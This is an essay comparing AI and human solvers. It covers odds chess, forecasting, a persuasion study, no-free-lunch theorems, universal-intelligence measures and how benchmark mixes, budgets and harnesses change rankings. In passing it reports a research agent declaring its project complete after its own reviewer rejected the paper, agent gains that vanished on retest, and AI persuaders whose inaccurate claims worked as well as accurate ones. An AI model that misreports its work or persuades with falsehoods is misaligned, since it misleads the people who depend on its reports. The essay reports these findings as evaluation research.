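Checkers is far harder than noughts and crosses, but the best people came close to playing it perfectly. In 1992 the world champion, Marion Tinsley, played 39 games against Chinook, a program written by Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta. Tinsley won four, lost two and drew 33. In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is also a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A perfect program could therefore have beaten Tinsley only in the few games where he made a mistake.

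A player who already plays perfectly can still get better at beating opponents who make mistakes. In noughts and crosses, the first player can open in the centre or in a corner, and both moves are perfect because neither risks a loss. Four of the eight possible replies to a centre opening are safe, so a beginner who replies at random gives the first player a winning position half the time. The only safe reply to a corner opening is the centre, so the same beginner gives the first player a winning position seven times in eight.

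### Chess with a piece missing

Nobody has solved chess, so nobody knows exactly how far the best players are from perfect play. One way to measure how much better than them it is possible to play is a game at *odds*, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. Textbooks usually value a knight at three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine. Between masters, the side that starts with an extra knight normally wins.

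Volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program built on a neural network, to play at odds against people. The results come mostly from the project's own accounts. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers. Kaufman collected the other two rook results in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

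| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time for each player | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| A knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14–2 |
| A rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
| A rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |

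In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could finish ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that grandmasters and international masters, the next title down, played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose international blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize. He won 20 to 14 after losing more games than he won on his first day. The next best result was a 25–32 loss.

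These games tell us more about how far the humans are from perfect play than about how far Leela is, which remains unknown. With correct play the side with an extra rook wins, so in every game that Leela won or drew at rook odds, the human made mistakes that together gave up at least a rook's worth of advantage. In Jerusalem, another strong chess program scored the players' accuracy. Nobody who scored below 97% beat Leela at rook odds, and some people lost with scores of 90% to 92%.

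How much better one player can be than another also depends on how long the weaker player has to think. Leela played at blitz speed even in Jerusalem, where its opponents had 90 minutes. Kaufman calculates that its results at rook odds matched a rating of 2909 in blitz and 2321 in the longer games, a fall of nearly 600 points. The opponents in the two sets of games were very different, so this is only a rough estimate. He estimates that a fair handicap in long games is a rook against an international master rated about 2400 and a knight against a strong grandmaster rated about 2600. Only two games in Jerusalem were at knight odds, and neither was against a grandmaster, so his knight estimate is closer to an informed guess.

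Leela's versions for odds games also play differently from ordinary chess programs. They avoid even exchanges, because having eight pieces against nine is better than having four against five, and they keep the position complicated until the human overlooks something. In tests against programs that imitate human players, Kaufman found them much better at odds games than any normal chess engine. Programs can therefore be much better at chess than the best people, and some of that advantage is available only to a program that specialises in beating players who make mistakes.

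### Forecasting and the limit that chance sets

Other tasks may be more like checkers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real-world tasks leave as much room to outperform humans as chess does. In many others, they think, chance causes unavoidable errors, and trained people are already near the limit. For example, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

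The limit that chance sets on a forecaster has an exact form. Suppose an event has probability p, given everything the forecaster could know, and the forecaster announces a probability of q. One common score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average this score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and lower is better. If p is 0.7, even a perfect forecaster averages 0.21. Someone who says 60% averages 0.22 and someone who says 90% averages 0.25. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim amounts to saying that for trained forecasters the second term is already small. The first term is not fixed either, because p depends on what the forecaster could know. A forecaster who can read more may face less chance. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, gives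 an example: to answer one question, the company's program read election results in Amharic from documents of Ethiopia's election board.

Some people forecast much better than others. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites research published in 2015 by Barbara Mellers and colleagues on *superforecasters*, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. So it was possible to forecast much better than ordinary forecasters did, and the dispute is about how much better than the best human forecasters it is possible to be.

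Programs reached that level in 2026. In February the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched a continuously updated comparison of AI models with people. Its professional forecasters were still ahead, but Metaculus projected that AI would pass them by the middle of 2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a separate test called ForecastBench, announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. On 5 September an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth.

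None of these results shows that AI has moved far ahead. Telling the Future explains that parity on ForecastBench means the results were statistically indistinguishable, so either side could still be modestly ahead. It calls the tournament results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". Winning a contest with hundreds of entrants also takes luck, and a finishing position does not show how much more accurate one forecaster was than another.

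The gap between solvers also depends on the kind of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* agrees that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but cites experts who say it still trails top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how the election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

If the programs now level off at parity with the best human teams, the result will fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but their prediction will have failed if the programs go on to beat those teams by a clear margin on the same questions. A limit on accuracy would not limit speed or cost, so a program that is only as accurate as a team of superforecasters is still a far better solver for someone who has to decide tomorrow. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that a language model does in half an hour the research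 and analysis that would take the author a week. According to Astral Codex Ten, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and needs weeks to answer.

### Persuasion

The evidence that a solver can do better than trained people is stronger for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, then rated the proposal again. A computer randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a chat unrelated to politics. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person.

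| Persuader | Preparation | Change in agreement, compared with the unrelated chat |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 points |
| The best tenth of a persuasion tournament | 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 16 paid hours of research, 25 practice conversations | 9.7 points |
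| AI models | A prompt telling them to give information | About 13 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the proposals that everyone argued for. They could win prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them received coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching cut the AI's lead, measured within each experiment, from 6.0 points to 4.1. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI's average.

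Most of the AI's lead came from speed. Debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each reply, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points.

The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one. Across the human and AI groups, persuasive effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so tripling the claims went with a gain of about four points. This resembles the bottom row of the speed table, where multiplying the effort adds a fixed amount to the result. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

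The chat program may have made the difference in speed larger than it would be elsewhere, because it didn't let anyone paste in text and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers would reply faster than a debater composing every message from scratch. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only written conversations between strangers, and note that human persuaders may do better face to face or with someone who already trusts them.

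Their fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

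Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the participants who answered again. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

Trained people are therefore not near the limit of how much a short written conversation can change someone's opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was narrower, since it concerned getting people to act against their own interests, and changing one's mind about a policy doesn't qualify. The donations are closer because they cost the giver money, but no one could lose more than £1. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

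## Is any agent best over all possible problems?

Leela beats grandmasters at chess and some language models out-argue debaters in writing, but each of those results concerns one kind of task. An agent that was better in general would have to outperform others across many kinds. All agents perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so that average can't identify a better agent, even though it seems the fairest test because it favours no agent's speciality.

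### The no-free-lunch theorem

Two boxes, A and B, may each contain a coin, so there are four ways to fill them. A solver wants a coin and can open only one box.

| Coins in A | Coins in B | Found by opening A | Found by opening B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With more boxes and more openings, a solver can use what it has already found to choose the next box. This doesn't help either, because whatever it has seen, exactly half of the fillings still possible have a coin in any given unopened box.

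Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the general result for any finite number of boxes and possible contents. For any two search methods a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where f is one way of filling the boxes, m is the number of boxes opened, d is the list of contents found, in order, and the sum runs over every possible f. Each list of findings therefore turns up equally often for both methods, so any score based on those lists has the same average. A method that moves towards higher values is no better at finding the highest one, over all problems, than a method that moves towards lower values or opens boxes at random.

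A similar theorem holds for prediction. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) illustrates it with sequences of three days, each with two possible outcomes. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods for predicting each day from the days before. Every method gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three, and none right in one.

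The theorem still allows some differences between solvers. Wolpert and Macready count how many different points a method has tried and ignore the time it took, so one solver can try the same points a hundred times faster than another and score no better. Two methods with the same average can also differ in their margins, since one may beat the other badly on a few problems and lose on many, but always narrowly.

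### Why agents in the actual world still differ

An average over all possible problems is almost entirely an average over noise. If each of 1,000 boxes holds either a 0 or a 1, there are 2^1000 ways to fill them, and listing the contents takes 1,000 bits. Fewer than one filling in a thousand can be described in more than ten bits less than that, because there are fewer than 2^990 descriptions that short. Nearly all the fillings therefore have no pattern worth exploiting.

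In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes the equal weighting of problems as a tool for proving other results, not as a claim about which problems people meet. If problem f comes up with probability P(f), a method's expected score is the sum, over all f, of P(f) times its score on f. A method therefore does well when it scores highly on common problems. On this account, methods for the travelling salesman problem work because researchers have fitted them to the kinds of map they care about.

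Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that when every problem in a set is equally likely, all methods tie if and only if rearranging the contents of the boxes always gives a problem in the same set. For example, if the set is "a coin only in A" and "a coin only in B", it doesn't matter which box a solver opens first. The set of "both empty" and "a coin only in B" doesn't meet the condition, so a solver should open B first.

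Such sets become rarer as the number of boxes grows. With three boxes, 15 of the 255 possible sets of fillings meet the condition. With ten boxes, 2,047 do, out of about 1.8 × 10^308. Igel and Toussaint think the problem classes that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition. In the travelling salesman problem, for instance, two tours that share most of their stretches have similar lengths. Shuffling the lengths among the tours would almost never produce a result that matches any real map.

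However, to choose a method, one has to know which problems are more common, not just that some are. Wolpert imagines two scientists who test the same theories on data they have held back. One adopts the theory that predicted the data best, and the other adopts the one that did worst. Over all possible worlds, the second scientist does as well as the first. Hardly anyone would copy the second scientist, so people evidently assume that the actual world favours the first. Wolpert says that nobody has managed to state this assumption mathematically.

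### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a particular set of weights in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and then give it a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
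| μ | An environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1 |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment to a chosen general-purpose computer, the *reference machine* |
| E | The set of all environments that a program can describe and whose total reward is never more than 1 |
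| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Equal weights are impossible here because there are infinitely many environments.

One of Legg and Hutter's example environments is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an agent that notices the bias can do better.

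An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom under the formula. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also gets a very low score, because chess is only one environment and has a fairly long description. A simple program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation would score higher than Deep Blue, since it can exploit basic regularities in many environments. If the program also remembers its previous actions, it scores higher still, because it can learn, for example, that alternating between two actions brings more reward.

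AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every environment that fits its experience, weights each by 2^(−K), and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate K for every environment. For the same reason, Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward.

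Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. In their example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who answers yes gets the note, and one who answers no loses it. By the thirteenth note a sensible player will be saying yes every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want their measure to favour the sensible player on average, and it does, because the same game without the shooting has a shorter description and therefore a larger weight.

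*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the justification based on Occam's razor.

### Changing the reference machine

The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the computer that runs it. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. The maze expert's expected reward is 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, and the card expert's is 0.3 in the maze and 0.8 in the card game. On machine 1, the shortest program for the maze has 2 bits and the shortest for the card game has 4. Machine 2 is the same computer with those two programs swapped.

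| Reference machine | Weight of the maze | Weight of the card game | Maze expert's score | Card expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.238 | 0.125 |
| Machine 2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0.106 | 0.219 |

The maze expert is ahead on machine 1 and behind on machine 2, although neither agent has changed at all.

Legg and Hutter knew that descriptions depend on the machine, and gave the standard reply that changing machines lengthens a description by at most the length of a translator program, which lets one machine run another's programs. They expect this length to be small for reasonable machines. The reply works well for comparing long descriptions, where a few bits hardly matter. But the weights are powers of two, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

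Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice of machine can reverse almost any ranking of agents. This result undermined the measure that Hutter had helped to invent.

AIXI can score very badly when it is measured with a different reference machine from the one it was built for. Consider an environment that gives no reward ever again if the agent's first action is the one this AIXI would take, and full reward forever after any other first action. If the second machine puts 99% of the weight on this environment, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The same construction works against any agent whose first action is known in advance.

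A similar trick makes any policy that a computer can follow score close to the maximum, even doing nothing. The environment behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, and gives no further reward once it acts. If this environment has enough weight, even the best possible agent for that machine will do nothing unless it expects almost no reward from doing nothing. The idle agent's score can therefore be arbitrarily close to the highest score possible on that machine, although the highest score may itself be low.

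Learning doesn't always correct for a bad choice of machine. An agent that only predicts a sequence is shown the correct answer whatever it guesses, so a bad choice causes only a limited number of extra errors. But an agent that acts may never discover its mistake, because it would have to take the action it expects to be disastrous.

### Natural machines and other replies

One objection is that these machines are contrived and nobody would choose them. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they can simulate one another, but found that no stable set of weights exists.

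Another proposal is to accept only machines that need short translators to and from some standard machine. This leaves the choice of standard machine open, and it may not exclude rigged machines. Leike and Hutter calculate that for a machine on which a favoured policy scores within 0.001 of the maximum, the translator for the standard machine's programs needs at most ten bits. The translator in the other direction must include the favoured policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" is very short.

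One could also judge agents by whether they eventually do well, instead of by the weighted score. Whatever the reference machine, some agents that explore enough eventually average as much reward over time as any agent could from the same position. But they must take actions that they know are probably very harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where no action makes any difference, because no agent could do better from there.

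In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), the logician Samuel Alexander compares agents without giving them numerical scores. He treats each environment as a voter that chooses the agent that earns more reward there. Simple majority voting can produce a cycle. Suppose agents X, Y and Z finish in the order X, Y, Z in a maze, Y, Z, X at cards and Z, X, Y at chess. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one.

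Alexander avoids such circles with an *ultrafilter*, a consistent rule for which groups of environments can decide the vote. If there are finitely many environments, every such rule lets a single environment decide every vote. With infinitely many, mathematicians can prove that other rules exist but cannot write one down. So the comparison needs no numbers, but someone still has to choose which groups of environments can decide the vote.

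Alexander, in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, accepts that agents probably can't all be ranked in a single order of intelligence, and gives a reason to distrust ordinary numbers as a scale. Suppose a master agent designs an endless series of agents, each much more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the master. If every improvement adds at least one point to a numerical score, the series must eventually outscore the master. Alexander therefore uses ordinals, which continue counting past infinity. The agents in the series can then have levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the master has level ω, the first ordinal after all of them.

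In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks, rather than all possible environments. The measure accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the new situations differ from those it practised on. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 10 games and the other after 10 million. They perform equally well, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

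Chollet's formula still requires someone to choose the tasks and their weights, but it makes those choices explicit. It is also hard to apply because it measures prior knowledge and the difficulty of new situations by the lengths of shortest programs, which no general method can calculate.

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) takes Leike and Hutter's result as a sign of a deeper mistake, which is to judge software by itself. Software does nothing until hardware runs it, so claims about the performance of software alone have no objective meaning. This is a good reason to count the machine as part of the solver, but it doesn't determine which solver is best, since one complete robot can still do better in some environments and another in others.

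Bennett proposes an objective limit on intelligent behaviour, using a finite set of statements that a given system can express. All tasks that can be defined with those statements get equal weight, because Bennett thinks unequal weights would mean the environment favoured some goals over others. But equal weights are also a choice, and their effect depends on which statements are in the set.

### Tasks that have no best solver

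There may be no best agent even for a single task. Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, study a game in which a predictor and an evader each choose 0 or 1 at the same time in every round. The predictor wins if, from some round onwards, it always matches the evader. For every predictor there is another that beats all the same evaders and at least one more, so no predictor is the best.

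There may be no best program even when every program gives the right answers and only speed matters. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that, for some problems, every program can be replaced by a drastically faster one. One version of the *speed-up theorem* gives a problem for which, if one program solves instances of size n in T(n) steps, another solves them in at most log₂ T(n) steps once n is large enough. For such n, if the first program takes 2^1000 steps, the second takes at most 1,000. The theorem also applies to the second program, so there is always a faster one.

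The linear speed-up theorem makes a program faster only by a fixed factor, whereas the speed-up in Blum's theorem grows with the size of the instance. But Blum constructed these problems for the proof, and every program for them is impractically slow, since otherwise repeated speed-ups would soon leave no time to read the input. The proof also gives no practical way to find the faster programs. And for any one size of instance there is a fastest program, because the number of steps cannot decrease forever. Blum's theorem therefore rules out a best program only when programs are compared across all sizes.

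### What dominance can order

Some comparisons need no weights. One agent *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Suppose three agents have these scores:

| Agent | Mazes | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 7 |
| Q | 8 | 6 |
| R | 4 | 9 |

P dominates Q, so P has the higher average whatever the weights. Neither P nor R dominates the other. If mazes have weight w and chess has weight 1 − w, P's average is 7 + 2w and R's is 9 − 5w. P is ahead if w is more than 2/7, and R is ahead if w is less. The weights also decide which of any two agents is ahead if each beats the other on at least one task, because enough weight on a task will put its winner ahead. Anyone who combines test scores into a single number has to choose such weights.

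Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a *partial order*. If P dominates Q and Q dominates S, then P dominates S, but it leaves some pairs unranked. Adding tasks tends to leave more pairs unranked. For example, if two agents are equally likely to win each of ten unrelated tasks, with no ties, the chance that one of them wins all ten is 1 in 512. Dominance is more common if agents that do well on one task tend to do well on others, and whether they do has to be measured.

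No agent dominates another over all the environments that a program can describe. Leike and Hutter prove this by taking any two agents that behave differently and finding a moment when they choose different actions. One environment gives full reward forever after the first agent's choice and nothing after the second's, and another environment does the reverse, so each agent beats the other somewhere.

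No agent dominates any other, even one that does nothing, so the fact that no agent dominates AIXI is less of an achievement than it once seemed. Bill Hibbard pointed out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that nobody would want AIXI to drive their car. Google's driving system would do much better because it starts with knowledge of the actual world, although it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

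Dominance is more useful over a limited set of tasks. A transworm that got through mazes faster than ordinary worms, and matched them at everything else worms do, would dominate them on worm tasks. The sceptical worm could still imagine a world in which only slow worms get fed, but that world would matter only if there were a reason to include it in the comparison.

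## What can reverse the ranking of two agents?

When neither of two agents dominates the other, their ranking depends on weights that people rarely publish. These weights are usually implicit in the number of hard tasks in a test, the time limit, the tools allowed or the method of averaging. Changing any of these can reverse the ranking even if the agents stay the same.

### Easy and hard tasks

In *Agentick*, Berseth (2026) tested very different agents on 37 puzzle games played on a grid, such as pushing boxes onto targets, each with four levels of difficulty. A program trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learned by trial and error from images of the game. GPT-5 mini, a general language model from OpenAI, had no practice at the games and read the grid as text.

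| Share of games solved | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.606 | 0.277 | 0.160 | 0.104 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.494 | 0.332 | 0.223 | 0.189 |

PPO leads only at the easy level. On a test made up of easy and expert games, PPO would come first if more than 43% of them were easy. With equal numbers from all four levels, GPT-5 mini leads by 0.31 to 0.29.

"PPO" here means 148 separate programs, one that Berseth trained for each game at each level. No program was trained on easy games and then tested on hard ones, so that does not explain the low expert score. Each program trained for two million steps at its own level, and most had almost stopped improving by the end. Longer training or another learning method might still change the ranking.

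A common statistical model of test results rules out such a reversal. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted the Rasch model to results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks. Each agent has one ability, θ, and each task has one difficulty, β:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with a task in place of the opponent. An agent with a higher θ is more likely to succeed on every task, so it ranks higher whatever the mix of tasks. No fixed values of θ for PPO and GPT-5 mini could produce the table above.

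Which tasks are hard also depends on the solver. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, draws on experience reviewing tasks for Terminal Bench, a test of agents that work through a text command line. A language model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, but it can get stuck on an interactive text menu that people find straightforward. A test that grades difficulty by human standards may therefore place some of the model's easiest tasks in the hardest level.

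Comparisons are even less reliable if the agents attempt different tasks. Suppose agent A solves 9 of 10 easy tasks and 27 of 90 hard ones, while agent B solves 72 of 90 easy tasks and 2 of 10 hard ones. A has the higher success rate on both easy tasks (90% to 80%) and hard ones (30% to 20%), but B solves more tasks overall, 74 out of 100 to A's 36. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, could easily arise in records of everyday use if people give their hardest work to the model they trust most.

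### Time and money

In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published RE-Bench, which set human experts and AI agents the same seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. When both had two hours, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours, and when both had a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent.

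Those agents are long out of date, but *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern. It compared two coding agents with past human contestants on a problem from AtCoder, a programming contest site. The problem has no known best answer, so contestants keep submitting better ones. The agents, one of which ran GPT-5.6 Sol, levelled off within a day, while the top ten contestants went on improving for days and overtook both. This was a single contest, and the top ten of a large field are not typical experts.

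Liu and colleagues also measured whether agents learn from their earlier work on a problem. They used a solver that starts afresh each time and keeps its best attempt as a baseline. If one such solver makes n attempts and another makes m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best. The first solver therefore wins with probability n/(n + m), which makes the odds n to m. By the Elo formula its lead is

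400 × log₁₀(n/m)

so ten times as many attempts are worth 400 points, whatever the problem. Liu and colleagues ran four agent systems on 14 problems with up to 100 million tokens each. Several gained faster than the baseline at first, but with the problems pooled, all four were gaining more slowly than it by the largest budgets. An agent in that position would do better to start again than to continue.

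How a budget is divided therefore matters as well as its size. On a shape-packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355. But in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of 26 engineering tasks, two shorter runs did not beat one longer run on any task. On the same test, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every time limit up to an eighth of the full one. The Claude models gained more from longer limits, so the short tests are a poor guide to choosing between the two for a long job.

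An hour of a person's time and an hour of a program's can cost very different amounts, so METR (2026) proposes comparing them by money. Its *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones. METR measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. After interviewing two frequent contributors, METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. It then ran six agents from a record of 85.56 seconds and found horizons between zero and $3,000. At $2,500 per 1%, an agent with a $3,000 horizon had made the program about 1.2% faster after spending $3,000.

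The apparent progress made by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR warns that its figure for human labour could be far too high or too low, and that a more economical set-up would have cut the agents' costs, most of which went on experiments. It also explains why a buyer can't count on doubling the gain by running a $1,000 agent twice. If the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, the second run has little left to find.

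Extra time can even make an agent worse. In one case in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents had to estimate redshift, the stretching of light from distant galaxies. They were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. Agents with no background information fell from −0.43 on a short time budget to −0.71 on a long one, apparently because they spent the extra time pursuing a wrong approach. Agents with some information rose from −0.61 to −0.38. The agents with no information therefore ranked first on the short budget and last on the long one.

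A short time limit can hide human ability too. Human experts wrote all the correct answers for *VeriWeb* (2025), a set of long research tasks on the web. When people had only 12 minutes per task, about as long as many AI agents take, they completed none of them.

Agents also don't always use the budget they get. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two research agents could check their remaining time and money at any moment, yet both left more than half of their money for model use unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper. Liu and colleagues restarted any agent that stopped early, so their results show how agents perform when someone keeps them working.

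### What counts as part of the solver

A language model only turns one text into another. To play a game or repair a program, it needs software that gives it a description of the current situation, carries out the action it chooses and controls how much of its earlier work remains in its input. This software is called a *harness* or scaffold.

The harness greatly affected the scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar video games with simple graphics. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet helped to found. Players get no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal. In line with Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, the test rewards players who need few actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each completed level:

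level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is close to the median for people playing the game for the first time. An AI that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Credit for beating the human figure is capped, and later levels carry more weight. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

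ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses on the same unpublished games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and compress the history when it gets too long.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
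|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% under the same minimal conditions as other companies' models, and 99.9% with the memory features its developer built for it. The first score is the one to use in a ranking of models, while the second matters more to someone deciding whether to use Astra.

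The harness also changes the order of Astra's own settings. Maximum effort scores eight points higher than high effort in the Standard harness but one point lower in the Provider Adapter. That one-point gap could be due to chance, since ARC Prize publishes results from single runs instead of averages.

People soon compared scores from different harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra also leads when both use the Standard harness, but mixing harnesses makes its lead look much larger.

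Identical conditions may still suit some models better than others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When Sol's reasoning was kept and its history summarised, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but the objection is reasonable, since the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

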